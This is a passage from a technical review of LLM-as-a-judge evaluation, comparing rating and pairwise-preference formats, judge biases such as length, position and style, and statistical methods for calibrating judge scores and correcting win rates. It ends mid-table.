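A judge's favoritism toward its own model family is hard to identify because the models may differ in quality. In Vossler and colleagues' MT-Bench data, Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratings averaged 4.54 for Claude v1 and 4.44 for GPT-4 on a 5-point scale, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 4.36 and 4.41. Each judge rated its own family higher, and Claude v1's rating relative to GPT-4's was 0.16 points higher with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Even if that difference is not due to chance, we can't tell from it whether one judge is biased or both are.

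Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, looked for warning signs in two-way verdicts. They fit a model with a latent preference for each item, which they interpret as the judge panel's consensus rather than the correct answer. On five benchmarks, the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Their risk score rises when the panel has no clear preference, or when a judge is uncertain or departs from what the other judges' answers predict. Where the data allow it, the score also rises when changing the order of the answers or the instructions changes the verdict.

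Keeping only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores reduced the error rate from 34% to 20% on Chatbot Arena, where the reference is human preferences, and from 23% to 6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In one Chatbot Arena example, every judge chose the response that people had rejected, but the judges' probabilities were extremely sensitive to the order of the responses. The method could not have detected the mistake if every judge had been confident and stable. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

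### What a small set of labels adds

A few dozen labels can show whether the shared factor is quality. In the three-judge example, suppose each judge's ratings have a variance of 1. The best estimate of the shared factor would correlate with accurate labels at about 0.85 if the factor is quality, 0.51 if it is the mixture of quality and length, and zero if it is length alone. With 50 labels, the standard error of these correlations is at most about 0.14, so we could usually tell the three cases apart.

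Reference labels also make it possible to estimate a judge's leniency. If the difference between the judge's rating and the label has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an estimate of average leniency from 50 labels has a standard error of 0.21 points. That may be accurate enough to correct a pass rate, but not to separate two systems that differ by a tenth of a point.

Results from Vossler and colleagues show the same trade-off. They labeled 5% of the questions on three benchmarks and used these labels to correct the judges' scores. The 95% intervals for the systems' ranks then contained the true rank 89% to 95% of the time, compared with 37% to 56% for bootstrap intervals without labels. But with so few labels, the correction was noisy, and on GPQA the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was only 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the plain average of the judges' scores.

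For binary preferences, reference labels are most useful on pairs where a suspected bias would favor the worse answer, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. On many other pairs, a judge that favors length and a judge that favors quality will choose the same answer.

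## Which format orders responses more accurately in direct tests?

A direct test has judges use both formats on the same material, then checks the resulting orders against a trusted one. The results are mixed. Direct preferences were more accurate on legal documents, pairs of chatbot answers and medical exam questions. Ratings were at least as accurate on academic papers, and irrelevant changes of style distorted ratings far less often than preferences. The size of the gap depends heavily on what else differed between the formats, such as the number of judgments and the length of the responses.

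### Lawyers and legal documents

Direct preferences had their largest lead in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as outlining a reply brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 documents at each of three quality levels. The prompts were identical except that they asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision and completeness. The documents therefore had an intended quality order that didn't depend on either format.

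Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged the documents. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task. The rubrics awarded points for specific elements and subtracted points for faults such as irrelevant material. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

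| Measure | Direct preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favor the better level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the right order after pooling the lawyers | 91% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The formats look much further apart on rank correlation than on single judgments because the correlation describes an order based on about 17 lawyers per task. Pooling modestly accurate verdicts produced a nearly perfect order. If each verdict is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 verdicts is right 93% of the time, close to the 91% in the table.

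Rubric scores gained little from pooling. Averaging removes errors that differ between lawyers, but adding lawyers can't fix a rubric that doesn't give excellent documents more points on average. Also, with only three levels, swapping two neighboring levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. The gap of 12.7 percentage points between single judgments (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6) is a better guide to how accurately one person judges in each format.

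The rubrics seem to have been too coarse for these documents. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on one criterion at a time, the two documents tied about three quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items concerned one of the six dimensions that the prompts varied, but most of those items were about completeness.

A rubric total also differs from a plain rating, because lawyers who scored with a rubric had to apply someone else's criteria, while those who compared documents could use their own. The study therefore compares two definitions of quality as well as two formats.

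### How much of the lead is due to length?

In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the document from the better level was also longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude write new versions of the good and intermediate documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new versions. The excellent documents' win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

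Suppose being longer adds L to the excellent document's win rate, being shorter subtracts the same amount, and all other differences contribute Q. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

The solution is L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance (13.3 of 20.3 percentage points). This estimate is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the share not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

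This model predicts that excellent documents would win 57.0% of comparisons if length had no effect, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up left out comparisons between good and intermediate documents and didn't repeat the rubric scoring, which may also depend on length.

A preference for longer documents isn't necessarily a bias. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal analysis often takes more words to cover exceptions and edge cases. The new versions may also have improved as they got longer.

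### LLM judges on the same documents

Eight LLM judges did the same tasks, and all eight favored the better level more often with direct preferences than with rubric scores. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Direct preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
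| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Four of the five rubric figures are below 50%, so those judges' scores favored the worse document more often than the better one. Deductions caused this for GPT-5.4, which awarded more points to better documents but also subtracted more from them.

| Level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
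| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Longer documents may simply have more places to find fault. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled scores ordered 71% of the pairs of levels correctly, up from 37%. Its pooled direct preferences also reached 71%, so on this measure the deductions account for the whole difference between the formats. Removing the deductions raised the lawyers' figure only from 57% to 60%.

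Among these five judges, the lead for direct preferences was smallest with GPT-5.4, so the deductions may not explain the much larger leads with the Claude models. The Claude models were also judging text written by another Claude model, which may have made the intended levels easier for them to recognize.

In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) cites the lawyers' results but still recommends rubrics as the default for law exams, because a candidate can contest a score that an examiner has justified criterion by criterion.

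### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In Landesberg's main test, described earlier, picking the response that GPT-5 rated highest out of four achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. To see how much the rating format contributed, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by rating each response and by choosing between the two. Picking the higher-rated response achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement, and following GPT-5's direct choice achieved 61.2%.

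Most of the difference came from ties. On 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied although the reference labels favored one response. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs when it compared the responses directly, and its verdicts were right 78.5% of the time. At least for this judge, then, many ties hid differences it could detect. Accuracy on these pairs was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

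Both figures for the possible improvement are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which is easy to judge. When Landesberg added the unhelpful responses to the main test, the overall correlation of GPT-5's ratings with the reference labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 67%.

Comparing answers directly didn't improve accuracy in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge either rated each answer once or compared all six pairs.

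| Judge | Prompts | Improvement achieved with four ratings | Improvement achieved with six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. But these samples are small, and GPT-5's ratings did far better here than in the main test (79.8% against 21%), so the tests must differ in more than the format. In another analysis, of 3,741 prompts with four answers each, preferences achieved 51.3% and ratings 20.7%, though the judge had compared all six pairs of answers for almost none of those prompts. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparing depends on the judge and the setting.

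Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the format. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's ratings alone yielded 69.4% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B's yielded 18.6%.

### Academic papers

A format can order items well and still lead to bad decisions if its scores are in the wrong place on the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) separated errors in ordering from errors in score placement, using submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They used the average score from each paper's human reviewers as the reference.

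In the main test, GPT-4o-mini read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers. It rated each paper from 1 to 10 and also made 1,160 direct comparisons, about ten per paper. The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with the Elo method, which changes a paper's score after each comparison by

32 × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. They then stretched the scores to fill the range from 1 to 10.

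The two formats ordered the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.422 for ratings and 0.410 for Elo scores, a difference well within sampling error. But an acceptance threshold of 6 excluded only 4.3% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6 when applied to the ratings, compared with 66.4% when applied to the Elo scores.

This apparent advantage came from how the scores were distributed. GPT-4o-mini rated 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, so a threshold of 6 rejected almost none of them. The researchers had stretched the Elo scores to cover the whole scale.

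Huang and Zhou confirmed this on all 11,513 submissions with human scores. They moved each format's threshold until it rejected 59.5% of the papers, the share that reviewers had scored below 6. Moving the threshold changes the decisions but not the order of the papers. The table shows how well each format's decisions matched the reviewers' scores, split at 6, as measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

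| Format | Threshold of 6 | Matched threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Elo scores | 0.076 | 0.079 |

With matched thresholds, ratings were slightly better, by more than sampling error would explain. The ratings used 3 calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for the Elo scores. On the 232 papers, with five calls per paper for each format, the average rating had a rank correlation of 0.482 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.410 for Elo.

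These results may understate how accurately comparisons can order papers. Elo scores depend on the order in which the program processes the comparisons, and Huang and Zhou note that a Bradley-Terry fit would make better use of the same data. A single round of ratings could not identify the top 20 papers because 87 of the 232 shared the highest rating, a practical weakness that rank correlation does not show.

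Neither format was good enough to decide which papers to accept. Even after the adjustment, ratings agreed with the reviewers much less than one human reviewer agreed with the others (κ of 0.112 versus 0.341). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small, older model and read only abstracts, so a stronger judge with the full papers might produce a different gap between the formats.

### Medical exam questions

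In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) tested which format better predicts how hard an exam question is. They used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) and 528 from the exam for physician assistants (PANCE). Real candidates had already answered these questions, which gives difficulty an unusually objective reference, though difficulty isn't the same as the quality of a response.

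Six open-weight models rated the difficulty of each question once, from 0 to 100. They also compared each question with at least 40 others, in both orders, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts. The researchers then repeated the fit with random subsets of the comparisons to see how many were necessary. The table shows rank correlations with real difficulty for three of the models.

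| Judge | Exam | One rating | 5 comparisons | 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | USMLE | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.424 |
| Gemma 4 31B | PANCE | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | USMLE | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.396 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | PANCE | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
| Gemma 3 27B | USMLE | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 3 27B | PANCE | 0.154 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

With 40 comparisons per question, direct preferences did better than ratings in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and exam. With five comparisons per question, they did better in 9, and on PANCE their average advantage almost disappeared.

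The test favors comparisons because they used many more calls to the judge. Each question appeared in 40 comparisons, and each comparison covered two questions and took two calls, one per order, so comparisons used 40 calls per question while ratings used one. At a temperature of zero, repeating the same rating prompt would have added little, but varying its wording or using the probability-weighted average might have improved the ratings.

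Length probably doesn't explain the advantage here. The guidelines for writing medical exam questions discourage unnecessary material and other superficial clues to difficulty. A model that used only basic features, such as question length and number of options, correlated weakly with real difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.228 and 0.100 on the two exams.

For Gemma 3, a weak judge, increasing the number of comparisons from 5 to 40 raised the correlation on USMLE only from 0.158 to 0.174. On questions held back for testing, a single rating from Claude Opus 5, a strong judge, had correlations of 0.443 and 0.488 with real difficulty, compared with 0.425 and 0.450 for a model that combined Gemma 4's comparisons with the basic features.

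### Planted distractors

In all the tests so far, a response's surface features were either associated with quality or left to chance. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, deliberately made them conflict with quality. They had responses rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. Four open-weight judges then rated the responses from 1 to 7 or compared pairs of them in both orders.

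The researchers recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, rewrote the other one, and counted how often the judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer. In a separate test, they used responses that followed their formatting instructions equally well, so the correct result was a tie.

| Judge | Flips in ratings | Flips in direct preferences | Ties in ratings of equal responses | Ties in direct preferences between equal responses |
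|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the rewriting flipped about 35% of direct preferences and 9% of derived ones. Each rate was nearly the same for all three kinds of distractor.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that ratings are more accurate, because a rating scale that hides small differences in style will also hide small differences in quality. In the test with equal responses, every response followed all the instructions and deserved the top rating, so ties were easy to produce. Some of the flips on MT-Bench may also have been justified, because OpenAI's o3-mini, which did the rewriting, may have made some weak answers clearer despite its instructions.

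A further experiment addresses part of this objection. The researchers paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and a program could verify which instructions each response followed. Ratings and direct preferences both usually identified the better response, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, direct preferences became much less accurate, particularly when that response broke only one or two instructions. Ratings still identified the better response about as accurately as before.

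Jeong, Park and colleagues similarly found in *The Comparative Trap* that LLM judges prefer long answers and authoritative tones more strongly when they compare two responses than when they assess each one separately. Seeing two responses together makes superficial differences stand out as well as real ones.

The distractors could also raise a model's place on a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive, those models climbed considerably in rankings based on direct preferences. Rankings based on ratings changed less.

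### Position bias

Direct preferences are also vulnerable to position bias, the effect of presentation order described earlier. Ratings avoid this bias only when each prompt contains a single response. When Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate papers in groups of five, a paper's position in the prompt affected its rating.

Asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, removes the bias toward one position but doesn't correct all the errors that bias causes. Suppose A is slightly better than B, so that the log-odds of choosing A would be 0.5 without position bias. Suppose also that these log-odds rise by 2 when A is shown first and fall by 2 when it is shown second.

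| Way of judging the pair | Share for A | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 62% | 0.50 |
| A always first | 92% | 2.50 |
| A always second | 18% | −1.50 |
| Average of both orders | 55% | 0.21 |
| Only cases where both verdicts agree | 73% | 1.00 |

If the verdicts from the two presentation orders vary independently, they contradict each other 77% of the time. Averaging both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts each identify the better response, but averaging understates the gap between the responses and keeping only consistent verdicts overstates it. Even when the judge sees both orders, position bias therefore leaves less information about which response is better and distorts the estimated gap.

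In Xiong and colleagues' study, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders for 69% to 86% of pairs. Keeping only those verdicts raised Gemma 4's accuracy on USMLE from 63.9% to 66.8%. But consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. On PANCE, Gemma 3 was consistent on 82% of pairs and correct on only 53.7% of those, while Nemotron 3 Super was consistent on 75% and correct on 65.3% of those.

### Do one judge's ratings and preferences agree?

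A judge's direct preferences often disagree with those derived from its ratings, at the rates of 23% to nearly 60% reported earlier. This disagreement doesn't show which format is wrong, and it can occur even if the judge uses the same criteria for both. If each format picks the right response 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs. We would expect most disagreements to occur on close pairs, and Bansal and colleagues found that annotators saw the responses in inconsistent pairs as closer in quality.

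Noise is probably not the whole explanation. In some pairs that Bansal and colleagues examined, people gave a higher rating to the answer with more information but chose the more accurate one when they compared the two. Seeing both answers may have made errors easier to notice, whereas comparison in the distractor experiments drew attention to style.

Direct preferences can also contradict each other by forming cycles. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses, and found cycles in 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. As in *TrustJudge*, the larger model was more consistent.

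The disagreement between formats also makes it harder to choose a fair reference. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its direct preferences, then used each to pick the best of several chatbot answers. People evaluated the chosen answers in both formats. The table shows how much each method's win rate exceeded the original chatbot's.

| How people evaluated the answers | Scoring model trained on ratings | Scoring model trained on preferences |
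|---|---|---|
| Direct preferences | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5 points | 4 points |

Training on preferences looked twice as good as training on ratings when people evaluated the answers with preferences, but slightly worse when they used ratings. A study that compares LLM judges with human preferences may therefore favor judges that give preferences.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in how surface features relate to quality seem to explain the sharpest conflict. In the legal study, the better document was almost always longer, so a judge that favored length would have looked accurate. When the researchers reversed the lengths, the lawyers chose the excellent document less than half the time. In the distractor experiments, the worse response used assertive or elaborate language, and direct preferences lost the most accuracy. We would expect both results if comparing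 responses makes judges more sensitive to every kind of visible difference.

The number of judgments matters too. In the medical study, direct preferences had about 40 times as many calls as ratings. In the study of academic papers, both formats had the same number of calls, and averaged ratings produced the better order. That study used a different judge and task, so it doesn't prove that the medical result would reverse with equal calls, but it shows that a format can appear more accurate because it had more calls.

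Ties help explain the results for chatbot answers. GPT-5's coarse ratings left most pairs tied, so direct comparisons had a lot of lost information to recover. Comparisons have less to add when the ratings already separate the responses. Under the break-even rule derived earlier, they must then be sufficiently less noisy than the margin, and GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons may not have met that condition.

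The type of rating also differs between the studies. The legal study used rubric totals with deductions, and for GPT-5.4 the deductions accounted for the entire gap in pooled accuracy. A simple 1-to-10 rating of the same documents might have done better.

Finally, the choice of reference can change which format does better. Huang and Zhou also had citation counts for 126 of the 232 academic papers. On this subset, Elo scores tracked the reviewers' scores better than separate ratings did (0.353 against 0.293), the reverse of the order on the full set. Neither format matched citation counts consistently better. Citation counts had a correlation of 0.308 with Elo scores, 0.238 with separate ratings, and 0.380 with the ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave when it saw five papers together.

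## What does calibration mean for ratings and for preferences?

A judge is calibrated if we can take its numbers at face value. For ratings, this means that the responses a judge rates s have an average reference label of s. If the responses it rates 7 average 5.8 on the reference scale, its 7s are 1.2 points too high. For soft preferences, it means that when the judge gives A a probability p of being better, the reference labels favor A in a share p of those pairs:

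average reference label of responses rated s = s

share of pairs won by A when the soft preference is p = p

A single binary verdict has no number to calibrate, but we can correct the win rate computed from many verdicts. Every method for doing this needs reference labels.

### Good order, bad calibration

Suppose A wins 55% of the pairs where a judge gives A a 0.80 probability of winning, 65% of the pairs at 0.90 and 80% of the pairs at 0.99. The judge's probabilities put the pairs in the right order, but each one is far too high, so the judge is poorly calibrated. If we assign the labels A and B at random, a judge that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't be used to order the pairs.

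Afrin and Shihab (2026) state the general rule in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that if a correction always gives higher original scores higher corrected scores, it can improve calibration but can't change the order. Accurate ordering therefore isn't evidence of calibration, and this kind of correction can't repair a bad order.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) confirmed this with 17 correction methods, four judges and five datasets of human ratings. Fourteen methods gave a statistically significant improvement over the raw ratings, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

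### Averages can hide failures

Suppose a judge gives A a 0.7 probability of winning in each of 100 coding pairs and 100 writing pairs. A wins 85 of the coding pairs and 55 of the writing pairs, which is 70% overall. The judge is calibrated across all 200 pairs, but its probability is 15 points too low on coding and 15 points too high on writing.

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. In eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization, their judges gave the probability that an answer was correct. In the main test, with eight small judges, the raw probabilities had an average squared error of 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

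One study compared two common corrections. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every probability by one constant, while Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Platt scaling fitted in a different domain did harm in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain did harm in 9%. Each test set had only 24 items, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that fitting a correction on a few labels from the new domain is better than reusing one from another domain.

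*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to preferences. Its method looks for groups of pairs where the judge's confidence is systematically wrong, such as pairs where the first answer is much longer, and corrects the confidence in each group. On five preference datasets, it reduced the worst calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, it beat corrections that apply one map to every pair. When the researchers specified which pairs belonged to which groups, the error for length fell by another 32% on average.

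Correcting groups separately can also change which response wins. If a judge gives long answers a 0.6 probability of winning but people prefer them in only 45% of such pairs, the correction reverses those verdicts. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The method needs many labels, though. The largest gains came from datasets with tens of thousands of labeled pairs, and on MT-Bench, with 709 pairs, the method only matched the accuracy of the best alternative. The reference labels were mostly human preferences, which may themselves favor long answers.

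### Linear correction of ratings

Under the Gaussian rating model, the corrected rating (r − b)/a is right on average for a response of any given quality, but it isn't calibrated. Suppose quality averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the corrected ratings add noise with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a corrected rating of 8 then have an average quality of 7, because ratings that high tend to include positive noise.

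A calibrated correction predicts the reference label from the rating instead:

reference label = α + β × rating + noise with standard deviation σ

The offset α and the slope β together correct for leniency and for a scale that is too narrow or too wide. The slope also shrinks the ratings of a noisy judge toward the average. The residual noise σ measures how far a single corrected rating may be from the label.

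*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fitted this model to 100 labeled responses on a 5-point scale and got α = 1.10, β = 0.86 and σ = 0.48. A rating of 3 therefore becomes 1.10 + 0.86 × 3 = 3.68, and about 95% of responses with that rating should have a label between 2.7 and 4.6.

The alternative in Morandi's study is a flow, a small neural network that shifts each score gradually and can fit a curve or a straight line. The table compares the two methods on 200 new responses. The last column shows how much the distribution of corrected scores differs from the distribution of labels, where 0 is a perfect match.

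| Method | Labels | Average error per response | Correlation with labels | Difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

The linear correction halved the error with 100 labels and gained nothing from 1,400 more, because it has only three parameters, while the flow kept improving with more labels. A flow on a single score can raise the correlation by straightening a curved relationship, but in principle it never changes the order of the scores, so its higher correlation doesn't mean that it ranked the responses better.

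The experiment's design favors the flow, because Morandi created the judge's ratings from GPT-4's scores with a formula that included a curve no straight line can fit. Morandi also ran the flow only once, but repeated the linear method 50 times, which confirmed that extra labels didn't help the linear method. A real judge's scale might be more irregular, or it might be straighter, which would leave the flow less to gain.

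### Matching distributions and using the explanation

Quantile matching, which ranked first overall in Subasic and colleagues' tests, has a slightly different goal. It replaces each rating with the human rating at the same percentile. If 20% of the judge's ratings are 3 or lower and 20% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a 3 becomes a 2.

Matching the distributions doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose human and judge ratings are both roughly normal, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Quantile matching changes nothing, because the distributions already match. But the responses the judge rates 5 have an average human rating of 4, as the linear correction would predict. Quantile matching works for estimating how many responses deserve each grade, but it makes extreme ratings of individual responses look more certain than they are.

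A correction can improve the order of responses if it uses more than the rating. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) converts the judge's written explanation into a list of numbers and uses them with the rating to predict the human score. Two responses rated 7 can then get different corrected scores if the judge criticized one for a factual error and the other for its tone. One version of the method predicts a preference from two separate ratings and the difference between the two explanations.

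### Correcting a win rate

Suppose system A truly wins a share θ of its comparisons with system B, with no ties. Let q₁ be the judge's accuracy on the pairs that A truly wins and q₀ its accuracy on the pairs that A truly loses. The judge reports a win for A when it is right about a true win or wrong about a true loss, so the observed win rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

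If p = 0.60, q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.70, then θ = 0.30/0.55, or about 0.545. The judge overstates A's win rate because it makes more mistakes in A's favor than in B's. With these accuracies, A's observed win rate would be 57.5% if the two systems were equally good, so an observed win rate of 56% would mean that A is the worse system.

The judge's overall accuracy isn't enough for this correction. If it were right 77.5% of the time on both kinds of pair, the same observed 60% would imply a true win rate of 68%.

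Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds error bars that include the uncertainty in q₁ and q₀. Suppose the example has 1,000 comparisons by the judge, and we estimate each accuracy from 100 labeled pairs. The usual 95% interval around the observed 60% is about 3 percentage points either way, but the interval around the corrected 54.5% is nearly 12 points either way, so we can't tell which system is better.

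Ignoring the LLM and having people judge 200 random pairs would be more precise, with an interval of about 7 points either way. Lee and colleagues calculate that when two systems are nearly equal, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must be right at least 85% of the time for this correction to beat using the same labels for human evaluation alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

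Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with labels for 10% of the pairs. The correction brought the average bias over 100 random splits of the data close to zero for every model, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were wide, extending 9 to 13 points on either side.

This formula works even if the labeled pairs and the new pairs have different shares of true wins, as long as the judge's accuracy on wins and its accuracy on losses are each the same in both sets.

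### One correction for several models

To save labels, a developer might estimate q₁ and q₀ once and use them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this on pass/fail grades, where the same formula converts a pass rate into the true share of correct answers. When two models share one correction, the estimated difference between them is the difference between their pass rates divided by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Sharing the correction therefore enlarges the observed difference but can never reverse its direction.

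That makes matters worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models. In Fiedler's test, Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro biology and mathematics questions. On biology, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Estimate of the difference | Biology | Mathematics |
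|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 | −0.046 |
| Shared correction | −0.330 | −0.089 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.002 | −0.037 |
| Prediction-powered estimate for each model | +0.149 | −0.009 |

Gemma was slightly better at biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points behind. The interval from separate corrections included the true difference, but it ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. On mathematics, the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the models, yet the interval from the shared correction still excluded the true difference.

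The prediction-powered estimate in the last row starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = labeled average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labeled items)

Suppose people prefer A in 52% of 200 labeled pairs, while the judge prefers A in 58% of those pairs and in 60% of 1,000 new ones. The labeled pairs seem to have been slightly unfavorable to A, so we raise the estimate by a fraction λ of the judge's 2-point difference. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 52% + 0.5 × 2% = 53%. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate, so λ approaches zero when the judge is uninformative. With the accuracies from the earlier example, the 95% interval would be about ±6 points, compared with ±7 from the labels alone.

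This method usually needs labels for each model. It was the most reliable in Fiedler's tests, but its interval for biology, +0.059 to +0.237, narrowly excluded the true difference.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend the approach to leaderboards. Their method gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of models, so the estimates can rely on the judge for pairs where it predicts human preferences well and largely ignore it for the rest. The method works for win rates, Bradley-Terry scores and average ratings. Sargent and colleagues prove that, with enough data, adding the judge never makes the estimates less precise than those from human feedback alone.

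### Calibrating repeated votes

If we ask a judge about the same pair several times and take a majority vote, 5 votes to 4 counts the same as 9 to 0. The majority result also depends on how readily the judge declares ties. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 12% to 38% of its votes on the same translations, depending on the prompt's wording.

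Their method learns from a small labeled set how to interpret the votes. It computes two numbers for each pair:

s = ½ ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

t = ln((tie votes + 1) / (all votes + 1))

The probabilities that A is better, that B is better and that they tie are then proportional to e^(βs), e^(−βs) and e^(η + γt), a variant of Davidson's model. The method fits β, η and γ to the labels. It chooses A or B if that answer's probability of being better is above 50%, and otherwise declares a tie. This rule minimizes the expected error if choosing the wrong winner counts twice as much as wrongly declaring or missing a tie.

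Suppose A gets 6 votes, B gets 2, and 4 votes are ties. With β = 1.5, γ = 1 and η = 1, A has a 55% probability of being better, so A wins. If the labels came from a task with more true ties and η were 2, the probability would be 36% for A and 54% for a tie, so the same votes would count as a tie.

The table shows results for 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, half in each presentation order.

| Task | True ties | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of calibrated vote |
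|---|---|---|---|
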